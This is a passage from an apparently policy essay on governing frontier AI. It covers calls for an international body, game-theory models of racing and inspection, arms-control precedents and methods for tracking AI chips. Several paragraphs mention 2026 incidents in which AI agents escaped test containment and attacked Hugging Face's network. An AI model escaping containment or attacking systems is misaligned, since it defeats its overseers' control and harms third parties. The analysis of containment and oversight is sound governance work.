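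Guterres welcomed the call the same day. He had already named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, in remarks quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He endorsed nothing beyond the call's text and left it to member states to explore the new institution, as he had in 2023. A UN scientific panel also published a brief on loss of control that day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

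### The scientists' letter

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems capable of advanced cyberattacks. The broadcaster CNA reports that they asked for an international body whose main tasks would be to set industry-wide standards for containing such systems and to keep a registry of significant security incidents that should eventually become public.

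The scientists wanted developers to start by keeping frontier models air-gapped (physically disconnected from outside networks) under independent oversight. They asked organisations to adopt strict containment standards immediately while governments worked out a formal regime, and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Six companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord the month before.

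This proposal fits the summer's incidents better than the Stubb–Støre call does, because it covers the testing stage. An inspector could also check whether a computer holding a model is connected to the internet more easily than whether the model would behave well if it were. But the proposal is narrower, and containment standards would do less about a model that a company deliberately releases, since most customers want AI agents for their ability to use the internet.

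### Does the argument need an international body?

A single country may be able to prevent harm from a frontier model even though that harm can cross borders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American, so American law could have required them to secure their tests. One government could reduce much of the present risk if it wanted to.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group in Berlin, makes a similar objection in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says societies are losing control of the companies that make AI, and politicians mistake this for losing control of the technology. Negotiating a global agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. He thinks the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives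 or fines in the billions.

Prosecutions might well make companies more careful. But hacking laws often require proof that somebody intended the break-in, which would be hard to get when an AI agent chose the target itself. Prosecution, like other uses of existing law, also comes only after the harm.

A better reason for an international body is that rivals need to check each other's promises. An American president who fears that China will overtake the United States may refuse to slow American companies down, and Chinese leaders may reason the same way. Each government might accept a limit if it could confirm that the other was keeping to it. A country without frontier developers cannot regulate an American laboratory directly, so inspections by an international body might be its only way to learn what happens inside one.

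### Engineering failures and normal technology

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. CNA reports that he sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of existential risk. He has a point, since the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face from a truly isolated (air-gapped) computer. The signatories evidently agree that containment failed, because air-gapping is an engineering remedy.

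Amodei and LeCun disagree about what would happen after engineers fixed the containment. If poor isolation is the whole problem, companies can deal with it as they do other security flaws, and an international body would need to do little more than publish good practice. Amodei argues that the agents' willingness to attack is a separate fault, which would become more dangerous as the agents became more capable. If serious incidents continued after companies tightened containment, LeCun's explanation would be harder to defend.

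Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that society has time to adapt because businesses and public services will adopt AI more slowly than its abilities improve. Adoption usually takes decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations have to change how they work and people hesitate to trust unreliable machines with important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the assumption that a more capable system must be harder to control, and point to ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

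Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, which they consider hard to enforce and likely to leave society dependent on a few developers. They prefer resilience, meaning that hospitals, banks and others should be able to withstand attacks and recover from them, whoever builds the AI. Their approach would conflict with an international authority that decided who could train a frontier model, but not with an international registry of incidents, because they support measures that help policymakers learn about the risks.

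The events of July raise a problem for part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Slow adoption offers little protection against agents that escape from the company developing them, because they can do damage without anyone outside adopting them. But the attack did little economic damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. One incident cannot show whether the damage would stay small with more capable agents.

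### Present harms and commercial interests

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is harming now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected in 2023 that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected problems such as exploited workers and biased systems. Guterres gave a milder version of this warning that June. In their 2026 declaration the Elders and their co-signatories asked governments to broaden AI safety to include its social, political and economic effects.

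In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested one form of this charge by showing news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential threats became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that readers can hold both concerns at once, but it does not show whether governments can address both with limited time for legislation and a limited number of officials who understand AI.

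The charge is most convincing where the two concerns would need different laws. A rule that covered only models above a high compute threshold would not help someone unfairly rejected by a simple hiring program. Incident reporting and access for independent evaluators could address both concerns, as long as governments did not count only catastrophes as serious incidents.

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, suspects commercial motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down. Karpf also notes that governments require the bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent. Without such a requirement, he expects outside evaluators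 to be paid less than the company's staff and eventually to seek jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

OpenAI's record gives this suspicion some support. Its 2023 proposal covered future superintelligence and exempted less capable models, and its leaders thought society's usual approaches were appropriate for the systems the company was then selling. Brockman, who signed the proposal, later gave money to a political group that favours light regulation. He may sincerely hold different views on existing and future AI, but his example shows how an executive can support an international inspector in principle without accepting much regulation in the meantime.

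The charge does not fit everyone who has issued these warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and the leaders who signed the Stubb–Støre call mostly govern countries with no frontier developer to protect. In their letter, the scientists reject relying on voluntary commitments, which the companies had just made at the White House. A commercial motive also has no bearing on whether a warning is true. Karpf mainly objects to self-regulation and wants government enforcement, so his criticism strengthens the case for a public inspector over one the companies choose.

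### Policy and language

The warnings of 2023 visibly affected British policy. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in the speech announcing Britain's testing institute. The Bletchley summit led to the scientific assessment that Bengio chairs, and the United States, Japan, Singapore and others also set up testing institutes. The institutes and the assessment's reports gave governments much more information about frontier AI. But the governments did not adopt the inspection powers in OpenAI's proposal, and Britain's institute still depends on developers for access.

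Official language changed more easily, and in both directions. The Bletchley declaration referred to "catastrophic" harm, but the Paris declaration 15 months later did not. In the same month as the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The incidents of 2026 probably did more to win political support for an international body than another set of letters could have done alone. The Stubb–Støre call makes demands similar to those of the red-lines campaign a year earlier, but this time serving leaders signed, and they cited the break-ins before the warnings from scientists and executives. The two influences are hard to separate, because politicians had learned from the warnings what the incidents might mean. Without the warnings, ministers might have treated the Hugging Face attack as just another security breach.

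Actual policy has moved less consistently since September. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, CNA reports. Lifting the block helped the institute, but the episode showed that a developer's home government can cut off a foreign evaluator's access. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents. But less than three weeks after von der Leyen signed a call to explore a new institution, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI.

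Britain did not sign the call at its launch, but Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement when his country leads the G20, according to Stanciuc. His government also agreed on 12 November to deepen cooperation with Norway on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either effort could lead to a more detailed plan for the body Stubb and Støre described. For now, the signatories have asked UN members only to explore creating one, and most of the developers it would inspect are in two countries that did not sign at the launch.

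## Why states might accept inspection

Even if limits on frontier AI would make both the United States and China safer, each may fear that the other would break them, or hope to secretly break them itself. Inspection alone can ease that fear, but it discourages cheating only if states that are caught face a penalty.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their frontier developers or let them race. The table gives illustrative payoffs for two standard games from game theory, with A's payoff first. Higher numbers are better.

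| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A restrains, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. If B restrains its developers, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining its own. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained their developers. A promise would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

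In the assurance game, both countries like joint restraint best, and each races only because it fears that the other will. With these payoffs, country A should hold back if it thinks country B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspectors could raise A's confidence above that threshold just by reporting that B is keeping its word.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on what a country expects to gain by winning alone. It is a prisoner's dilemma if the winner would dominate its rival for decades, but closer to an assurance game if an unrestrained race would probably end in loss of control, which would hurt the winner too. Trump's remarks at a press conference on 20 November 2026 supported both views. He repeated that whoever wins "SI" (super intelligence) wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive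 momentum in ties* (2026). But he worried that the technology "may be too super" and said that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, would set up joint guardrails, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

The two governments may also see the race differently. If Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI and American leaders did not, proof of American restraint might persuade China to hold back, but proof that China was holding back would only make racing more attractive to the United States.

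### How a race affects safety

Precautions take time, so a race can make the winner's AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

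A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's formulas give the probabilities of disaster in the table, which depend on what the teams know about one another's capabilities.

| Teams, enmity and *μ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
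|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. If *e* is 1 and the leader's capability exceeds the next team's by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it takes every precaution. Public information is sometimes safer than private information, as in the last row, where enmity is low and capability matters little.

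This result suggests that inspectors should be careful about what they report. If they revealed that a rival was only weeks behind, the leader might cut its safety testing. But teams in the model learn only about capabilities and cannot make enforceable promises about precautions. Inspectors would make such promises more credible by confirming that both sides were keeping them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than competition would allow, and they note that secrecy can hinder the necessary trust. An agreement could therefore limit inspectors to reporting whether a country complied, not how capable its models were.

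The model also assumes that the race has one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers build one AI system after another, and a company in second place can still let a dangerous agent escape.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose that a country gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *S* if others catch it, and that the probability of detection is *d*. Its expected payoff from cheating is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dS*, so cheating does not pay when

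*d* > *G*/(*G* + *S*).

If the gain from cheating (*G*) is 100 and the penalty (*S*) is 400, the probability of detection (*d*) must exceed 0.2 to deter cheating. Inspectors could therefore miss almost four violations in five. If the penalty is only 100, *d* must exceed 0.5. With the original penalty, a gain of 1,600 would raise the threshold to 0.8.

A strong enough threat turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the payoff table, A gets 4 if it races while B restrains. If the expected penalty reduced this to 2, A would prefer to restrain and get 3, as long as it expected B to restrain too.

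False accusations make deterrence harder, because a country has less reason to comply if others might punish it anyway. If inspectors wrongly accused a compliant country 10% of the time, with the same penalty of 400, *d* would have to exceed 0.28.

Inspectors must also detect cheating before the cheater gains a lasting lead. After that, the cheater might be able to ignore sanctions and its rivals might be unable to catch up, so *S* would be much smaller. Suppose that a secret training project takes six months and that inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering it each month. Their chance of discovering it before it ends is about 26%, above the 20% threshold. But if the other country needs two months to respond, inspectors must discover the project in the first four months, and the chance of that is about 19%, which is too low to deter it. Faster training would leave even less time.

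### Why arms control is rare

Countries rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement could often save them the cost of an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, since a country could reassure others by letting inspectors look anywhere. The difficulty is that those inspectors would also learn things that would help their own country in a war.

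Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that may arm and one that monitors it. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough for the monitoring state to detect cheating quickly, but not so much that it would do better to exploit what it learned by attacking or arming. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the model implies that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

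Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. Some of the sites they wanted to see were palaces where he lived, and the security agency that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was helping his opponents at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials worried that inspections would endanger the regime. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

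Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspectors because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They failed to limit land and air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so checking compliance would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

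The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they could not accept them themselves. Negotiators settled instead on access to a single production facility and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

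The cases cover very different weapons and periods, and their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That suggests the trade-off is important, but it does not show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. Politics also affects what governments will accept. Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections partly because they came to think their generals were protecting their own bureaucracy more than military strength. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to its New Books Network page.

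### Model secrets and military data centres

For frontier AI, the trade-off could be worse than it was for missiles, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. Even without the weights, the inspector might learn a training method that helped a rival catch up. The United States has more of these secrets to lose because its developers are ahead. China has a more closed political system, so inspectors there could discover other things that its government wants to hide.

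Frontier AI also has both civilian and military uses. States want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology, a problem for arms control that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*. A ban on AI chips would be fairly easy to check, but it would sacrifice medical research and ordinary software along with dangerous models. A narrower rule would preserve the civilian uses but require inspectors to find out what the chips were being used for.

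Civilian data centres offer the best opportunity for an agreement. The largest are few in number and usually owned by companies, so inspectors could visit them without entering a military base. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear materials. Countries produce these in a few large plants, which inspectors can monitor more safely than the military sites where weapons might be assembled.

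Military data centres are much harder to open to inspection. An inspection could reveal how a country analyses intelligence or plans operations, as well as which buildings an enemy should attack. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided a similar problem by concentrating on civilian facilities. An AI agreement could also exempt military sites, but a country could then move a forbidden training project there. The exemption would be safest if the exempt sites had too few chips to train a frontier model, although the other country would still need a way to confirm this.

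The amount of inspection needed also depends on how strict the limit is. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because one hidden warhead matters much less to a country that already has a hundred. Similarly, an agreement that slowed AI development on both sides might work despite some uncertainty about compliance. A ban on superintelligence would need more intrusive inspection if a single hidden project could give the cheater a decisive advantage.

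An outside inspectorate could reduce the trade-off if it reported only whether each country was complying. But both countries would have to trust it to report violations and keep their secrets, and the infiltration of the teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Better sensors could also help, either by detecting activity from a distance or, like the missile sensor, by confirming one fact while hiding the rest.

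### The US–China talks

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' written versions of the agreement, which are nearly the same except that the Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". The matching texts are better evidence of an agreement than one government's account would be.

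The texts leave the most important details open. The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese network, for instance, Washington could explain that it had not ordered an attack. But each government chooses what to report, so the channel would not help either of them discover a secret training project by the other.

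Stan reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House, who had already rejected global governance of AI while in New Delhi, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift" towards it.

In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, but that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This kind of cooperation is relatively safe because governments can share testing methods without revealing model weights or test results. For the same reason, it would not show whether either country had tested its models properly.

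Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. It does not mention inspection or military AI. Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day, but KJZZ found no details of what they would contain or how the two countries would apply them.

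Bessent described a more specific understanding on 20 November. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. By contrast, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had issued a written declaration on nuclear risks in Shenzhen the day before.

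TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. Monitoring might be difficult even with access to military records, because a record of human approval would not show whether the officer had seriously considered the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

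Competition continued throughout the talks. On 16 November, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, restraint would be less attractive to China, which might have to accept second place.

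American leaders may not feel secure enough to slow down even with a large lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans keep worrying about China catching up even though evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind. Some suspect that China has an advantage the tests miss. Inspectors could check some of these suspicions, for example by finding out whether China has a large undeclared data centre. But if the anxiety depends as little on evidence as Qian believes, a reassuring report might not change American policy.

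Broader military talks are also moving slowly. By early December the two countries had not completed a memorandum on preventing military accidents, although their armed forces met regularly, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days. Neither government had publicly accepted inspection of its data centres, developers or models.

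### What middle powers could demand

Middle powers have no frontier projects to give up in exchange for inspections, but they can set conditions for access to their markets. They could allow a company to sell its models there only if independent evaluators had tested the models and auditors had examined how the company managed the models' risks. A company that wanted those customers might agree even if its own government had signed no treaty. The Stubb–Støre call asks for independent evaluation but does not make market access depend on it.

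The EU already does some of this through the AI Act. The Act places duties on providers of the most capable models, and these duties fall mostly on American companies. A large market can therefore impose conditions on foreign developers, though a smaller one might not be able to.

Smaller countries would do better to act together. Suppose that accepting an audit costs a developer $2 billion, including the risk of leaked secrets, and that each country's market brings it $500 million in profit. If only one country demanded an audit, the developer would leave that country rather than accept. If five countries demanded and recognised the same audit, the developer would accept, because leaving would lose it $2.5 billion. If each country insisted on a separate audit at the same cost, the developer would be better off leaving all five.

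The threat to exclude a developer also has to be believable. A country that carried it out would deprive its own businesses and hospitals of useful models, and might weaken its defences against cyberattacks. The developer could hold out until voters complained. Exclusion is also harder to enforce for open-weight models, because people can download copies even if the developer stops doing business in the country.

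The American government could make the developer's choice harder. It has already temporarily blocked British evaluators' early access to American models. It could also forbid a developer from admitting foreign auditors, or retaliate against the country that demanded them. KJZZ reports that Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, middle powers would have fewer chips to inspect on their own territory.

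Audits would also have to cover internal testing and use, where the Hugging Face attack began, and companies are likely to resist that more strongly than checks on finished models. Even audits that broad would not cover a military model that nobody sells. Making market access conditional on audits is therefore a more promising way to get inspectors into commercial developers than to reassure the United States and China about each other's secret projects.

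## Counting and locating AI chips

Before inspectors can judge what a country is doing with its AI chips, they have to find out how many it has and where they are. Chips are a good starting point because they are much easier to count than the other things a frontier model needs, such as algorithms and datasets, which a developer can copy in minutes. A frontier project needs thousands of chips, which are expensive, take up space and use a lot of electricity.

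Few companies can make AI chips. TSMC fabricates almost all the leading ones and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the other bottlenecks. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A country would have to replace all of these suppliers to produce frontier chips in secret.

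### How many chips matter

Researchers often measure chips in H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 30,000 chips perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that rate, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's and South Korea's laws, in about 96 days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $900 million. With 3,000 chips, the same training would take more than two and a half years.

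At this threshold, inspectors can therefore tolerate losing track of a few hundred chips, but not 30,000. They also need to visit more than once a year, or a developer could start and finish a training run between visits.

The 96-day result depends on how efficiently the chips work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second for each chip. That rate is plausible for training with less precise arithmetic, and it would cut the time to 39 days.

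### Factory records and sales registers

A chip register would begin at the factory, where inspectors would record each chip's identity and then follow it through testing, packaging and installation. They could compare the number of chips with the amount of memory and packaging that other firms supplied. If the figures agree, a large batch is unlikely to have gone missing. But factory records cannot account for chips made before the register began, and thieves or smugglers may divert chips on the way to a customer.

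Scher and colleagues propose identifying chip buyers from several years of sales records, collected from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records, which would expose less about each firm's customers than the complete records would. Scher and colleagues expect the records to reveal even secret government projects, because these have probably bought chips from ordinary suppliers at some point.

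But a sales record proves only who bought a chip, and the buyer may have moved or resold it. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, servers containing Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said on 30 November 2026 that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. If so, the chips ended up in China even though Gigabyte's sales record was accurate.

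It is much easier to find out who owns an AI chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch identified the buildings housing only 15% of the 20.2 million, but it looked only for large sites. Inspectors with legal powers could trace more owners and locate more chips.

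### Declarations, counts and seals

Next, the owners declare the number, type, identity and location of their chips. A declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to check, though it proves nothing by itself. It also makes concealment riskier, because a government that has signed a false list cannot easily claim it left out a data centre by mistake.

Under the draft treaty, monitoring would start on the first day at the largest sites, those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. It would extend to sites with more than 1,000 by day 10 and to those with more than 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest clusters the treaty covers, down to 16 H100-equivalents, would take two years. Starting with the largest sites makes sense because they hold most of the chips and could be used to break the rules fastest. The pace looks optimistic, though, given that several EU countries were late even in appointing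 their AI regulators.

Inspectors do not have to check every chip in a declared data centre. Suppose that 1% of the entries in a large inventory are false, perhaps because the chips have been moved elsewhere. A randomly chosen chip then has a 99% chance of matching its entry, and the chance that *n* chips all match is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, inspectors need to reduce this to 5%:

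*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

Inspectors must therefore check 299 chips. The number is almost the same whether the inventory lists 20,000 chips or a million, but it depends heavily on the share of false entries. If a country secretly removed 30,000 chips from an inventory of a million, 3% of the entries would be false and 99 checks would be enough. If it removed only 1,000, inspectors would need 2,995 checks.

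Sampling from the list cannot reveal chips that are missing from it. In the earlier example of a site that declared 20,000 chips and had 26,000, all 20,000 entries could be true. Inspectors should therefore also choose racks at random and check that the chips in them are on the list. They need to arrive at short notice, since an owner with a week's warning could borrow chips from another site to replace any that are missing.

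Between visits, inspectors can rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals, which break or visibly change when someone opens what they protect. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has removed chips from a rack since the last visit. It doesn't prove that the inventory was correct when inspectors applied the seal, and a skilled state might forge a replacement. Technicians may also have a legitimate reason to break a seal, such as replacing a faulty chip. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin visits, counts and camera monitoring immediately if governments let them in.

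### Satellite images and electricity

Finding undeclared sites takes other methods. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and must shed the same amount of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower beside a small building stands out in a satellite image.

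Smaller sites are harder to recognise. The last column of the table uses the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power use | Likely cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 29 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 289 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 7.9 years |
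| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 79 years |

At present, then, a site too small for satellites to recognise would also be too slow to reach 10²⁶ FLOP by itself. There is little evidence about how small a site satellites can recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

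Electricity records can reveal a building that uses a great deal of power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and aluminium smelters use power in the same way as data centres. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using up to 500 MW. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. Governments may be willing to share electricity data because it is less sensitive than most intelligence. A site with its own generators would not appear in a utility's records, but satellite images might still show its cooling equipment.

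Satellite images and power records are most useful for justifying an inspection of a building, since neither proves that it contains AI chips. Technicians, builders and suppliers may know more about what is inside. Even a secretive project needs many of them, so Scher and colleagues recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

### Locating a chip remotely

A chip can also help prove its location. A server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret digital key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels at most about 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

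This distance is a maximum, because indirect cables and slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A reply in 10 milliseconds to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, because the round trip over fibre would take at least 37.5 milliseconds. Inspectors could not tell from that reply whether the chip was in Malaysia or Singapore. Signals travel faster by radio than through fibre, so inspectors who suspected a radio link would have to allow for a distance of up to 1,500 kilometres.

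Several servers in different places can narrow down a chip's location. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. The imprecision is an advantage for a government that fears giving an enemy a list of targets.

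The method depends on keeping the key secret. Scher and Thiergart explain that someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, for example by having a computer near the server reply in its place. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before rival states could trust remote checks. If a chip doesn't reply, inspectors would have to visit, because it may be broken, switched off or in another country.

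### Which parts are feasible

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, examine eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping new chips under control, finding hidden ones, and stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules. They then ask whether each task would still be feasible if a violation required fewer chips.

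Koopmanschap and Barten consider control of new chips feasible today because so few factories make them. If tracking failed, governments could halt production as a last resort. They also expect monitored sites to be controllable, because inspectors could have the power cut off if they could not establish what the chips were doing. Both conclusions assume a great deal of political cooperation. The paper does not cover legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

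Inspection is weakest at finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them. If a government does try, they cannot rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden. The 30,000-chip project in the first calculation falls within that range, so the best available methods could miss a site able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months.

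Registering every new chip would make hidden chips easier to find, because the hidden stock could no longer grow. If the computing power of chips sold continues to grow 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold before the register began would also shrink to about 40% of total computing power after one year and 16% after two. But some of those older chips could still be enough for a forbidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips may be impossible to trace to an owner, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

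### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best evidence that chips can disappear from the official record. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an interview about CSET's research, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Scher and colleagues put the number at 100,000 to 1 million H100s but give no source.

Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped move about $12 billion of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be 300,000 to 400,000 chips. The alleged shipments could account for most of the estimate Tavenner cites, so adding the two figures could count the same chips twice. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security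 chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said there is no evidence that its chips were diverted.

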